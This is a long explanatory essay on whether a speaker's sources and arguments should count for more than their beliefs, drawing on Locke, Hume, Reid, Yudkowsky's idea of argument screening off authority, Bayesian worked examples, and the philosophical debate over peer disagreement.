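# Should a speaker's sources and arguments count for more than their beliefs?

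## What is the difference between weighing a belief and weighing its support?

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or the next town comes from other people. When a speaker makes a claim, a listener can weigh both the fact that the speaker believes it and the support for it, meaning the sources and arguments the speaker offers. Philosophers, probability theorists and psychologists have all asked how much each should count. So have the rationalists, a community of bloggers centred on the website LessWrong who write about how to reason well.

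Suppose you and a friend reach a bus stop late on a Sunday evening, and she tells you the last bus has gone. She might say only that. She might add that she looked at the timetable this morning and it lists the last departure at 11.40. Or she might explain her reasoning in full: the timetable on the post lists the last Sunday departure at 11.40, the clock across the road shows 11.52, and the board that announces late buses is blank. Her conclusion is the same each time, and she may be equally sure of it, but the more she tells you, the more you can check. If she only states her conclusion, you can only ask yourself how far to trust her. If she mentions the timetable, you can read it yourself. If she explains her reasoning, you can test every step and might catch a mistake she missed, such as reading the Saturday column.

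John Locke (1690), in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, drew the same contrast with a theorem. One man believes that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles because he has followed the proof and seen at each step why it must be so. Another believes it without looking at the proof, because a mathematician of good reputation affirms it and such mathematicians usually tell the truth about these things.

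When your friend at the bus stop says the bus has gone, her belief that it has gone is only one of the facts about her that might matter to you. Her confidence is how sure she is, which may differ from how sure she sounds. Her sincerity is the match between what she says and what she believes. Her motive is whatever she gains if you accept the claim; perhaps she would rather share a taxi. Her competence is her ability to get such things right, which depends on whether she knows the route and reads timetables carefully. These vary independently, so a sincere friend can misread a timetable, and a friend who wants a taxi can be telling the truth. David Hume (1748), in *Of Miracles*, weighed the chance that a man who reports a miracle should "either deceive or be deceived" against the chance that the miracle really happened. Deceiving is a failure of sincerity, and being deceived is a failure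 of competence. Hume also distrusted witnesses who have an interest in what they affirm, who hesitate, or who insist too violently. Thomas Reid (1785), in *Of Reasoning*, observed that when a witness has no apparent reason to lie, his word carries weight "independent of his moral character".

A speaker's support for a claim consists of sources and arguments. A source is what the speaker relies on, such as a document, a measurement, an observation or another person. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the sources to the claim. Either can be wrong even if the other is sound. If a friend tells you when a train leaves, she may have reasoned correctly from an outdated timetable, or she may have looked at the wrong column of a current one. Distance from the source matters too. Locke cited a rule of English law under which a court would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy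 of the copy, and he thought the same caution sensible everywhere, since each retelling adds a chance of error.

Support also usually reaches a listener through a speaker. When your friend tells you what she read this morning, you have only her word for it until you look. If she cites a source, you still have to trust her, but about what she read on a sheet of paper rather than about the bus. She is less likely to be wrong about that narrower claim, and you can check it more easily.

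### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any case of one person telling another that something is so. Hardly any of them doubt that people gain knowledge this way, but they disagree about how and when, as Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) explains. Hume and his successors think a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker. Hume held that our trust rests only on experience, because we have found people mostly honest and their reports mostly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a modern version, in which the hearer must have reasons to think the testimony reliable that do not themselves come from testimony, and must have no undefeated reason to doubt it. Some of Hume's successors want evidence that people in general speak the truth, and others want evidence about this speaker on this occasion. Without some such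 rule, they say, you could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger merely because you knew nothing against him. Critics reply that almost nobody could meet the requirement. If you check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, you go round in a circle or never stop, and a three-year-old has checked next to nothing. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, the philosopher James Van Cleve is reported as answering that people make thousands of direct checks in ordinary life, such as hearing that there is beer in the fridge and finding it there. He accepts that small children's trust, though useful to them, gives them no justification in the strict sense.

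Reid and his successors hold that a hearer may trust by default. In his *Inquiry* of 1764, which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints, Reid described two matching natural tendencies, to speak the truth and to believe what people tell us. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children and strongest in the most experienced adults, but we observe the reverse. He added that if hearers began from neutrality, most could find no reason to believe "the thousandth part of what is told them". The default no longer applies once the hearer has good reason to think the speaker mistaken or dishonest, and some of Reid's successors also want the hearer to watch for such reasons. Their opponents still find the default too generous. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, reporting that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You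 have no evidence against the story, yet it would seem rash to believe it. Elizabeth Fricker has proposed a compromise in which adults need positive reasons and young children do not. The two camps have drawn closer, and few philosophers now defend anything close to Hume's full position.

The dispute makes little difference in the case of the friend at the bus stop, because you know her and have plenty of reasons to trust her. It matters more with strangers. But both camps accept that a speaker's word alone can justify a belief, which is awkward for anyone who would ignore speakers and consider only the support they offer.

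### How far a bare statement should move you

What you should believe after hearing a speaker depends on what you thought beforehand and on how closely the speaker's statements follow the facts. Probability theory makes this relation exact. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior is the person's credence before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

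Suppose you arrive at the stop with a credence of 0.4 that the last bus has gone, and your friend tells you that it has. You know her well enough to guess that she says this 90% of the time when the bus has gone and 15% of the time when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio of her statement is 0.90 divided by 0.15, which is 6. Multiplying your prior odds of 2 to 3 by 6 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a posterior of 0.8. Counting evenings gives the same answer. Out of 100 evenings like this one, the bus has gone on 40, and she says so on 36 of them. The bus is still to come on the other 60, and she says it has gone on 9 of them. She is therefore right on 36 of the 45 evenings when she says the bus has gone, or 80%.

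A speaker's competence, sincerity and motive all affect your credence through the likelihood ratio. If your friend badly wants to share a taxi, there might be a 60% chance that she says the bus has gone when it has not. The ratio then falls to 1.5 and your posterior to 0.5. If she is equally likely to say it whether or not the bus has gone, the ratio is 1, and her statement should not change your credence.

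A listener's prior can matter as much as who is speaking. In Locke's story, a Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes froze so hard in winter that it could bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the ambassador's strange tales because he took him for a sober man, but now he was sure the ambassador was lying. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, a statement with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability only to about 0.6%. Hume, who used a similar story about an Indian prince and frost, thought that the prince "reasoned justly", although the prince was wrong. Seeing a piece of ice would have settled the matter faster than hearing from more honest ambassadors.

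### Three strengths of the thesis

The idea that support should count for more than belief has a strong, a middle and a weak form, and people who defend one often end up answering objections to another.

The strong thesis is that a speaker's beliefs are irrelevant to whether a claim is true, and that a listener should look only at the sources and arguments. Locke came close to this. He called the opinion of others "no true ground of probability", and remarked that if it were one, people would have reason to be Catholics in Spain and Lutherans in Sweden. But he did accept the testimony of people who vouch for what they have observed as a ground of probability, and he wanted a listener to consider how many witnesses there were and how honest and skilled they were. Reid accepted some opinions as evidence too. He listed the authority of good judges as a kind of evidence in its own right, noting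 that Britain's highest court often relied on physicians in questions of medicine and on lawyers in questions of law.

Reid's position is stronger than Locke's. If beliefs were irrelevant, experts and fools alike would be no more likely to believe a claim when it is true than when it is false (a likelihood ratio of 1). Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives a clear counterexample, in which a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising assertion about rocks without offering an argument. The listener reasonably assigns a probability of 90% to the geologist's assertion and 10% to the boy's. Locke's worry about Spain and Sweden is still a good one, but it concerns people who all took their opinion from the same source, so it is a reason to ask where a belief came from before counting how many people hold it.

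On the middle thesis, a speaker's beliefs matter only as a sign of evidence that the listener lacks. Your friend's certainty at the bus stop counts for something because she may have seen a notice that you haven't. Once you have all her evidence, you learn nothing more from her belief. Yudkowsky defends something close to this. He holds that someone who fully knows the arguments has very little left to learn from authority, and he calls this relation screening off. The middle thesis is harder to defend when you and your friend have both read the timetable, but she thinks the bus has gone and you think there is one more. She has no evidence that you lack, yet her belief might still be a sign that you have misread the timetable.

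The weak thesis is that when you can judge a speaker's support for yourself, your effort is better spent on the support than on the speaker. Someone can accept this and still treat beliefs as evidence in their own right, because the thesis is about what is worth studying. A speaker's belief can raise or lower your credence in one claim. Support can do that too, but you can also correct it and use it again. For example, if you learn that the Sunday service ends at 11.40, you know something about next Sunday. The thesis doesn't apply when you can't judge the support. If Locke's second man cannot follow geometry, he would gain nothing from looking at the proof and does better to ask whether the mathematician is competent.

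Zack M. Davis (2024) expresses the attitude behind all this in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*: "I usually don't care much about other people's beliefs". He wants to learn about the reality those beliefs are supposed to track. The remark is part of his case against organising discussions around the Ideological Turing Test, in which you try to state an opponent's view so well that its holders would take you for one of them. "Usually" and "much" leave room for exceptions, and Davis makes one for people he suspects of hiding their motives. He also listens to the other person in the hope of learning something. His position is therefore closest to the weak thesis.

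### What to conclude and what to say

Davis's remark could be about evidence or about how to treat people, and it is easy to mistake an argument for one view for an argument for the other. A listener's conclusions should depend on the evidence, but what it is right to say or ask also depends on courtesy, the time available and the purpose of the conversation. At the bus stop, you may be right to lower your credence because your friend wants a taxi, and still have good reason not to tell her so. Asking whether she really believes what she just said might produce useful evidence, but it might also insult her. You might also ask what she thinks even when her answer won't change your credence, because the two of you have to decide together whether to start walking.

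Locke observed that people easily mistake good manners for evidence. They think it arrogant to set their own opinion against a learned doctor's, so they give way, and the doctor's view seems to have won. But "I may be modest, and therefore not oppose another man's persuasion", he wrote, and such modesty does not show that the other man is right. Only proofs and arguments can do that. Locke was far gentler about conduct. He asked for patience with people who do not yield at once, and for time to let them go over the account again, because few people can recall all the grounds of a belief on demand, and it would look foolish to drop one as soon as somebody produced an argument they could not answer. A reply posted under Davis's essay makes a similar distinction. The commenter suggests that looking for the strongest argument on each side is part of finding out whether a claim is true, while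 understanding how a particular person sees it is most useful when you want to persuade that person or work with them.

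## Once you understand the argument, does the speaker's belief add anything?

If a speaker's belief matters only as a sign of evidence you lack, it should stop mattering once you have that evidence. Yudkowsky argues for this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* by comparing two pairs of speakers. In the first pair, Barry, the geologist, and Charles, the delinquent boy, each make a bare assertion about rocks. The listener, Arthur, has only their reputations to go on, and he gives Barry's statement a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. In the second pair, David makes a surprising statement about physics and supports it with detailed arguments and references. Ernie makes an equally surprising statement, but his argument depends on several leaps of faith. Both say they could not give anyone a better explanation. Arthur again gives the first statement 90% and the second 10%.

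Yudkowsky then gives Arthur the missing information. Barry and Charles make equally good, full technical cases, with references that check out. David and Ernie have similar credentials (perhaps both are physicists, or both clowns). As long as Arthur can follow the technical detail, he should still think David far more likely to be right than Ernie, but Barry should now have at most a small advantage over Charles. Arthur therefore had much more reason to ask for Barry's argument than for David's credentials.

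Authority and argument moved Arthur equally far when he had only one of them, but you can't work out how strong two pieces of evidence are together just from how strong each is alone. In Yudkowsky's example, a sidewalk has a 90% chance of being slippery if a sprinkler is on. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, so if you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%. Once you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90% whether or not you know it is night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

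Yudkowsky thinks that truth, argument and expert belief form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments tend to believe the claim. When you hear that an expert believes something, you can infer that a good argument probably exists, and from there that the claim is probably true. If you have the argument in front of you, you can skip the first inference. In symbols,

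P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief, and the right side is the probability given the argument alone.

### What screening off requires

The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956, after his death. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, states Reichenbach's idea as two conditions. An argument screens off an expert's belief from the truth of a claim if:

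1. The belief is evidence for the claim when you know nothing else: P(truth | belief) > P(truth).
2. Once you have the argument, the belief makes no further difference: P(truth | belief, argument) = P(truth | argument).

Evidence can be screened off only if it supports the conclusion in the first place. In Weatherson's example, a detective finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that she was there when the crime took place, he learns nothing more about her guilt from the prints.

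He also gives an example from the 2008 American presidential election. Massachusetts voters were much more likely than Alabama voters to choose Barack Obama. But polls showed pro-choice voters in both states supporting Obama at about the same rate, a little under two to one. So if you know a voter is pro-choice, learning which of the two states she lives in hardly helps you guess her vote.

The polls of pro-choice voters don't show whether the state still matters among other voters. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, use a stricter definition under which it couldn't, because the second condition must hold whether the screening fact is true or false. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds that Reichenbach's wording is ambiguous between a strict and a weak reading. Yudkowsky needs the strict reading because Ernie's argument is bad. If only good arguments screened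 off belief, Arthur might still have to ask whether Ernie was a physicist.

### A worked example

Suppose your prior for a claim is 0.5. A good argument for it exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert believes the claim with probability 0.9 if the argument is good and 0.1 if it isn't. Among 1,000 claims like this, we would expect 500 to be true.

Of the 500 true claims, 400 have a good argument. The expert believes 360 of those, plus 10 of the 100 without one, which makes 370. Of the 500 false claims, 100 have a good argument. The expert believes 90 of those, plus 40 of the other 400, which makes 130.

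The expert therefore believes 500 claims, of which 370 are true, so her belief alone should raise your probability from 0.5 to 0.74. Good arguments exist for 500 claims, of which 400 are true, so a good argument alone should raise it to 0.80. The expert believes 450 of the claims that have good arguments, and 360 of those are true, so learning that she also believes the claim should leave your probability at 0.80.

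Her doubt would make no difference either. Of the 50 claims that have a good argument but that she doesn't believe, 40 are true, so the probability is still 0.80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) has a similar case with a barometer. If you know the air pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely whether the mercury has fallen or the barometer is broken. The strict definition also holds, because without a good argument the probability is 0.20 whatever she believes.

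The expert's belief alone supports the claim less than her argument does, because she sometimes misjudges arguments. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give a formula for how much support is lost along a chain. Her belief raises the probability of a good argument from 0.5 to 0.9, which is 80% of the way to certainty, so you gain 0.24, or 80% of the 0.30 you would have gained from the argument itself. In a chain that meets the strict definition, the belief can never add more support than the argument.

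The calculation treats the expert's belief as an observation like any other. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, calls this simple Bayesian orthodoxy and objects that it asks too much of real people, who would need to have decided in advance how likely every expert was to make every possible report. You will rarely know that an expert's figures are 0.9 and 0.1, but the structure of the chain is enough to show that her belief is redundant.

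The asymmetry between argument and authority depends on the expert making mistakes. Muñoz (2018), in *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, describes two thermometers, one that tracks the temperature perfectly and another that tracks the first thermometer perfectly. Once you know either reading, the other gives you no further evidence about the temperature. Similarly, if an expert believed a claim exactly when there was a good argument for it, her belief would screen off the argument just as the argument screens off her belief.

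Muñoz thinks that if you can see both thermometers, you should still rely on the first, because the second is evidence about the weather only through the first. He makes the same point about testimony. If Alice tells you that Bob wrote to her with some news and then shows you the letter, you no longer need her word, even though the letter proves her right. Muñoz calls the letter a disqualifier. A defeater would instead give you a reason to distrust her evidence or reject the news, as the letter would if it didn't match what she told you.

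A good argument can disqualify an expert's belief in this sense without casting doubt on the expert. If you later hear that she is a fraud, you have to reconsider a claim you believed on her word, but perhaps not one you believed because of an argument you had checked yourself.

### When the expert can see something you can't

Now suppose that the expert can also see counterevidence that you cannot. Counterevidence exists with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, whether or not there is a good argument for the claim. The expert believes the claim with probability 0.9 if the argument is good and there is no counterevidence, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. You have read the argument and it is good, so your credence is 0.80 before you hear what she thinks.

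If the claim is true, the probability that she believes it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first term covers the cases without counterevidence, and the second covers those with it. If the claim is false, the probability that she believes it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. Her belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 / 0.50 = 1.64, which raises your odds from 4:1 to 6.56:1, a credence of about 0.87.

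If she doesn't believe the claim, the ratio is 0.18 divided by 0.50, or 0.36, so your odds fall to 1.44 to 1, a credence of about 0.59. You understand the argument as well as before, but her opinion can now change your credence a lot, and can lower it more than it can raise it.

| What you know | Expert sees only the argument | Expert also sees counterevidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert believes the claim | 0.74 | 0.79 |
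| The argument is good | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The argument is good and the expert believes the claim | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The argument is good and the expert doesn't believe the claim | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The expert's doubt matters because it suggests that counterevidence exists. Yudkowsky illustrates this inference with two dice. Seeing one die doesn't help you predict the other, but if you also know that they add up to 7, and one shows a 6, the other must show a 1. Her opinion depends on both the argument and the counterevidence, as the total depends on both dice. You know that the argument is good, so if she still doesn't believe the claim, the probability of counterevidence rises from 0.18 to 0.66.

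If she tells you what she has seen, her belief becomes redundant again. If the argument is good, your credence should be 0.88 without counterevidence and 0.44 with it, whatever she believes. Her unexplained doubt left you at 0.59, between the two, so it is well worth asking her for the reason.

Her belief alone has also become a better guide than before, at 0.79 instead of 0.74. If counterevidence existed for 60% of false claims instead of half, her belief alone would be worth slightly more than the good argument alone. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that this can happen when a chain fails the strict definition, and illustrate it with haemophilia in the British royal family. Queen Victoria's son Leopold had the disease, and his daughter Alice passed the gene to her son Rupert. If you know only that Alice was a carrier, Rupert's chance of having haemophilia is one half. If you know only that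 Leopold had it, the chance is slightly higher, because Alice might have been a haemophiliac herself, and then Rupert would certainly have had it. So the grandfather's illness can be stronger evidence that Rupert had the disease than the mother's being a carrier, even though the grandfather is a generation further from him.

### What the conclusion depends on

Yudkowsky's equation holds if you have the whole argument, you can judge it, and the speaker's belief is connected to the truth only through that argument. He acknowledges that you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority, for reasons that concern the first two conditions.

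If part of the evidence is missing, you can still learn about that part from the speaker's belief. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two events with two separate common causes will usually remain correlated even when you know about one of the causes. *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (2013) uses simple examples to show that screening off may fail when some of the causes are missing from the account.

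Yudkowsky accepts that Barry keeps a small advantage, because good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence. He adds that hearing all the evidence a speaker considered doesn't remove this advantage. Suppose Barry would have found any counterevidence and told you about it. If he presents a good argument and mentions none, your credence should be about 0.88 on the figures above. If Charles presents the same argument, your credence should be 0.80, because he may never have looked for counterevidence.

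His other concession is about judgement. He says that if you can't follow an argument, you hear only "mystical syllables", and your response depends largely on the speaker's authority. Even if you can follow it, you may have to judge some steps by an intuition that takes thirty years to acquire. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), which asks when people should defer to their own future opinions, separates judgement from information. In one of its examples, Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and certain that he can drive perfectly, so he has good reason to distrust that later judgement. You might also distrust a later opinion because you expect to have forgotten something by then. An expert can have better judgement than you or more information, and giving you her information won't give you her judgement.

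Suppose that you can tell good arguments from bad ones 70% of the time, an expert can do so 90% of the time, your mistakes are unrelated to hers, and there is no hidden counterevidence. If the argument seems good to you, your credence in the claim should be only 0.62, because you may have misjudged the argument. It should rise to 0.77 if the expert believes the claim and fall to 0.32 if she doesn't. Her belief can't raise it above 0.80 here, because it only helps you find out whether the argument is good.

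In the blog post *Assessing the evidence differently*, the evidence gives a woman about a 1% chance of having a disorder, but someone takes it as strong support for the diagnosis. His opinion doesn't make the diagnosis more likely, because it only shows that he has made a mistake. But people easily get confused by problems like this, so if you aren't sure of your own calculation, his opinion might be a reason to check it. The same doubt arises when someone as able as you has seen the same evidence and disagrees.

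You can have reason to doubt your reasoning even if you made no mistakes. Muñoz imagines someone who correctly follows an immensely long and complicated argument. This person knows that they struggle with easier arguments, so they should suspect that they went wrong somewhere, even if the argument is a proof that guarantees its conclusion.

A speaker's belief can also be linked to the truth independently of the argument. In another of Muñoz's examples, you read in the Times that the Associated Press, a news agency, has reported something, and then you read the agency's report yourself. The Times story adds nothing if the paper simply passes such reports on, but it is further evidence if the editors would have refused to print a report they found to be false. Someone who has repeated an experiment gives you the same kind of evidence when she tells you she believes the published result. Beliefs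 sometimes affect the facts as well. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and bring it down, even if its accounts were sound.

Yudkowsky thinks that even with these qualifications, the speaker usually counts for only a little. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself, but a stronger argument can easily outweigh that difference. He says he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books "because algebra trumps authority". Algebra is a favourable example for his view, because a short calculation can contain everything relevant to the question and a reader can check every line.

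Few arguments are like that, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment under *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He said that outside a few technical fields, full technical cases are rare, and so are audiences who can understand them. Even when people seem to give one, their arguments are "often only a small fraction of what convinced someone". Yudkowsky had avoided this problem by having David and Ernie say that their explanations were the best they could give and included everything they had taken into account. Real speakers can rarely do this, since a doctor, for example, may have seen hundreds of patients but be able to describe only three.

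Hanson's objection can make a large difference. Suppose the expert has a second argument that she never mentions. Whether the claim is true or false, this argument is as likely to be good as the first, and independent of it. She believes the claim with probability 0.9 if both arguments are good and 0.1 otherwise. Once you find that the first argument is good, the probability that she believes the claim is 0.74 if it is true and 0.26 if it is false. Her belief therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.85 and raises your probability for the claim from 0.80 to 0.92. But the reasons she leaves out might add very little if, for example, she believes the claim mainly because her teachers did.

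Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was surely right, but that people tend to give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments. Even experts copy one another's opinions, he said, and mathematical errors go undetected. He agreed that it is a mistake to believe a layman's plausible words over mathematics you can't understand. He also made an exception for global warming, where there are so many relevant observations that you would do even worse checking them yourself than choosing whom to trust. In general, though, he thought it wiser to rely more on argument and less on authority wherever you can.

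That reply defends a habit rather than the equation. The equation applies to an argument that you have in full and have judged correctly, so it can't settle whether people who have half an argument usually defer too much or too little. A reader who answered Yudkowsky in 2024 thought that many people now defer too little. He wrote that popular cranks are skilled debaters and that their audiences overestimate how much of the technical argument they have understood. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a listener who has checked only part of the argument may miss it.

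## What if an equally able person has seen the same evidence and disagrees?

Suppose you and your friend have both read the timetable and are equally good at reading timetables, but you expect one more bus and she thinks the last one has gone. She has no evidence that you lack, so if her belief should still change your credence, the middle thesis is false.

Philosophers call someone in your friend's position an epistemic peer. Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), counts two people as peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Perhaps no two people are exactly equal in these ways, but we can still call them peers, just as we call two people the same height when they are not exactly so. In Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement*, you count someone as a peer on a claim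 if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. A person can be your peer in Kelly's sense without your counting her as one in Elga's, and this matters in politics.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that if your judgement conflicts with someone else's, one of you must be wrong. If you have no more reason to suspect her of the error than yourself, he said, you have to retreat to "a state of neutrality".

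### Kelly's early view

Kelly thought Sidgwick was mistaken, though he agreed that two peers are on an equal footing before they look at the evidence. Once they have judged it, one may have judged it better, and that is a good reason to prefer her conclusion. You can think your friend has made a mistake this time without thinking her less able in general, just as two equally good chess players don't always draw. Which of you is reasonable depends on which conclusion the evidence supports. If you have read the timetable correctly, you can expect a bus as confidently as before, and your friend should change her mind.

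He supported this with a thought experiment about Newcomb's Problem. In this puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Kelly supposes that the philosophers who know the arguments are about evenly divided between one-boxers, who take only the closed box, and two-boxers, who take both. He then imagines another world with exactly the same arguments, in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to be a one-boxer. Nobody there has persecuted two-boxers or found a decisive new argument.

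Kelly thought that a student who has carefully studied all the arguments should be no more confident of one-boxing in a world where everyone favors it than in ours. In the unanimous world, she could still imagine able people defending two-boxing with arguments she has already read. He argued that whether those people would be reasonable depends only on how good the arguments are, so it shouldn't matter to her whether the people actually exist.

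Kelly stipulates that there is no deep explanation for the unanimity, but the student has no way of knowing that, which makes the example less convincing. If a hundred able people studied a question separately and all reached the same answer, that would be a strange coincidence unless the arguments for it were better. The student might reasonably suspect that she had underrated those arguments.

Kelly also argued that counting a peer's belief would mean counting the same evidence twice. If you ask your friend why she thinks the bus has gone, she will mention the timetable and the clock, but not her own belief that it has gone. It seems odd for you to count her belief as a reason when she doesn't. Kelly suggested that once you have the evidence, you might learn nothing more from her belief, just as an insurance company that knew how recklessly a teenager drove would learn nothing more from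 his age. He didn't consider this argument decisive. Even if both peers' opinions count, he said, the original evidence still counts too, and it can favor one opinion over the other.

### The equal weight view

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes five friends, including you, who agree to add a 20% tip to their dinner bill and split it evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you don't, each of you is right equally often. Neither of you is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks you should consider the two answers about equally likely.

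A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each of you gets the right answer 90% of the time, your mistakes are unrelated, and you never make the same mistake. Out of 100 dinners, we would expect both of you to be right on 81, only you on 9, only your friend on 9, and neither of you on 1. Once you know that the two of you disagree, you can rule out the 81. You are right on 9 of the remaining 19, so your credence in $43 should fall from 90% to about 47%, and so should her credence in $45.

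Elga argues for the same conclusion by asking what would happen if you favoured yourself. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you initially think you are equally good at it. Nobody tells you the results. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You could conclude that you were a much better judge than she was just by comparing your answers with hers. Elga finds this absurd, even if you are the better judge.

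On his equal weight view, your credence in your answer should match how likely you thought you were, before working it out, to be right if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. If you had no view on that beforehand, it should match what you would think if you set your working aside. For someone you count as a peer, that is 50%. But it might be 80% if it is a hot day and you know that your friend can't think straight in the heat and that you can.

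The circumstances also explain why you don't have to take every answer seriously. If your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks you can stay almost as confident as before. You have checked your answer against the total, which is much safer than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't. But you can't argue that the answer is $43 and therefore she made the mistake, because she could use the same argument against you. Christensen concludes that you have to judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If two watches of the same make and with equally good records show 4.10 and 4.20, you have no reason to trust one of them just because you are wearing it.

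### The drugged reasoner

Your friend's answer of $45 is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well you have judged the evidence. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a case where nobody disagrees with you. You volunteer to test a drug that makes 80% of people get almost every logic puzzle wrong, though they feel normal and are extremely confident in their absurd answers. You drink a cup of coffee and try a practice question, in which all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. You correctly conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters tell you that the drug was in the coffee.

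Christensen thinks you should become much less confident, even if you are among the 20% who are immune to the drug and your reasoning was perfect. If you have no other clue about whether you are immune, your confidence in your answer should be roughly 20%. Finding your answer obviously right doesn't show that the drug left you unaffected, because the people it does affect say the same about their answers.

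The puzzle's premises still guarantee that Ferdinand is not a bull, and a friend who drank no coffee can remain certain of it, even if she knows about yours. Christensen thinks this is because you have to set aside some of your reasons, however good they are, when you can't trust yourself to judge them. So higher-order evidence can matter to one person but not to another who knows the same facts.

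This also gives him an answer to Kelly's worry about counting evidence twice. Suppose Alice believes a claim because of evidence that Ben also has. It is reasonable for Ben to count her belief even though she doesn't, because he can check his judgement against hers, but she can't check hers against itself.

### Kelly's change of mind

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, a sequel to his earlier paper, Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion should usually make some difference. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. The proof is correct, and she is practically certain of it. She shows it to a colleague she respects, who studies it carefully and says it is unsound. A second colleague independently says the same, then a third, and eventually the whole profession.

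Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. He adds that the first colleague's opinion must already have counted for something. If she could ignore it completely, she would be just as confident when she entered the second colleague's office, and could ignore that opinion too. She is right and her colleagues are wrong, but she has no independent way to check this. To give their opinions no weight, she would have to be certain that the mistake was theirs.

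Kelly still rejects the equal weight view. Suppose the evidence you share with a peer supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You correctly arrive at 0.2, but your peer misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If you split the difference, you both end up at 0.5. Kelly objects that the evidence then plays no part in the result, since the same two opinions would have led you to 0.5 even if the evidence had supported 0.8. On his new total evidence view, the evidence and both opinions count, so you should move towards 0.5 but stay below it, because the evidence supports 0.2.

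| View | You (0.2, correct) | Your peer (0.8, mistaken) |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's early view | Stay at 0.2 | Move to 0.2 |
| Equal weight view, as Kelly describes it | Move to 0.5 | Move to 0.5 |
| Total evidence view | Move to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 | Move to the same place |

Kelly thinks splitting the difference also makes it too easy to become reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but you and your peer both misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Neither of you is reasonable, and when you compare notes you learn only each other's mistaken credence. Yet on the equal weight view, you should now both be at 0.8. Elga could reply that he doesn't recommend averaging in general. But he does want you to set your own reasoning aside, so it is hard to see how the evidence could bring you to 0.3.

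The total evidence view doesn't specify exactly how much a peer's disagreement should change your confidence, and Kelly denies that there is a general answer. A correct proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's doubts should lower your confidence only a little. If very many peers have judged the evidence independently, their judgments can matter far more than the evidence itself.

These arguments all depend on the assumption that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence. Kelly doubts this. If 0.7 and a slightly lower credence are both reasonable, he sees no need for two people who hold them to change their minds. Christensen replies with a case in which two doctors study the same patient's records. One gives a simple diagnosis a credence of 65%, and the other gives it 35% because a rival diagnosis seems to fit the data better. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciating,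 and Christensen doubts that the first doctor could go ahead with it while admitting that the other doctor's credence was just as reasonable. The example is persuasive for large differences, but it gives two people little reason to worry about a difference between 0.70 and 0.68.

### Do judgments screen evidence?

Weatherson traces the dispute to a choice between two principles. Suppose you judge from some evidence that a claim is true. If judgments screen evidence, then once you know your judgment, the evidence makes no further difference to what you should believe. If evidence screens judgments, then once you have the evidence, your judgment makes no further difference. Either principle would stop you from counting the same evidence twice. Yudkowsky's equation is similar to the second principle, but with an expert's belief in place of your own judgment.

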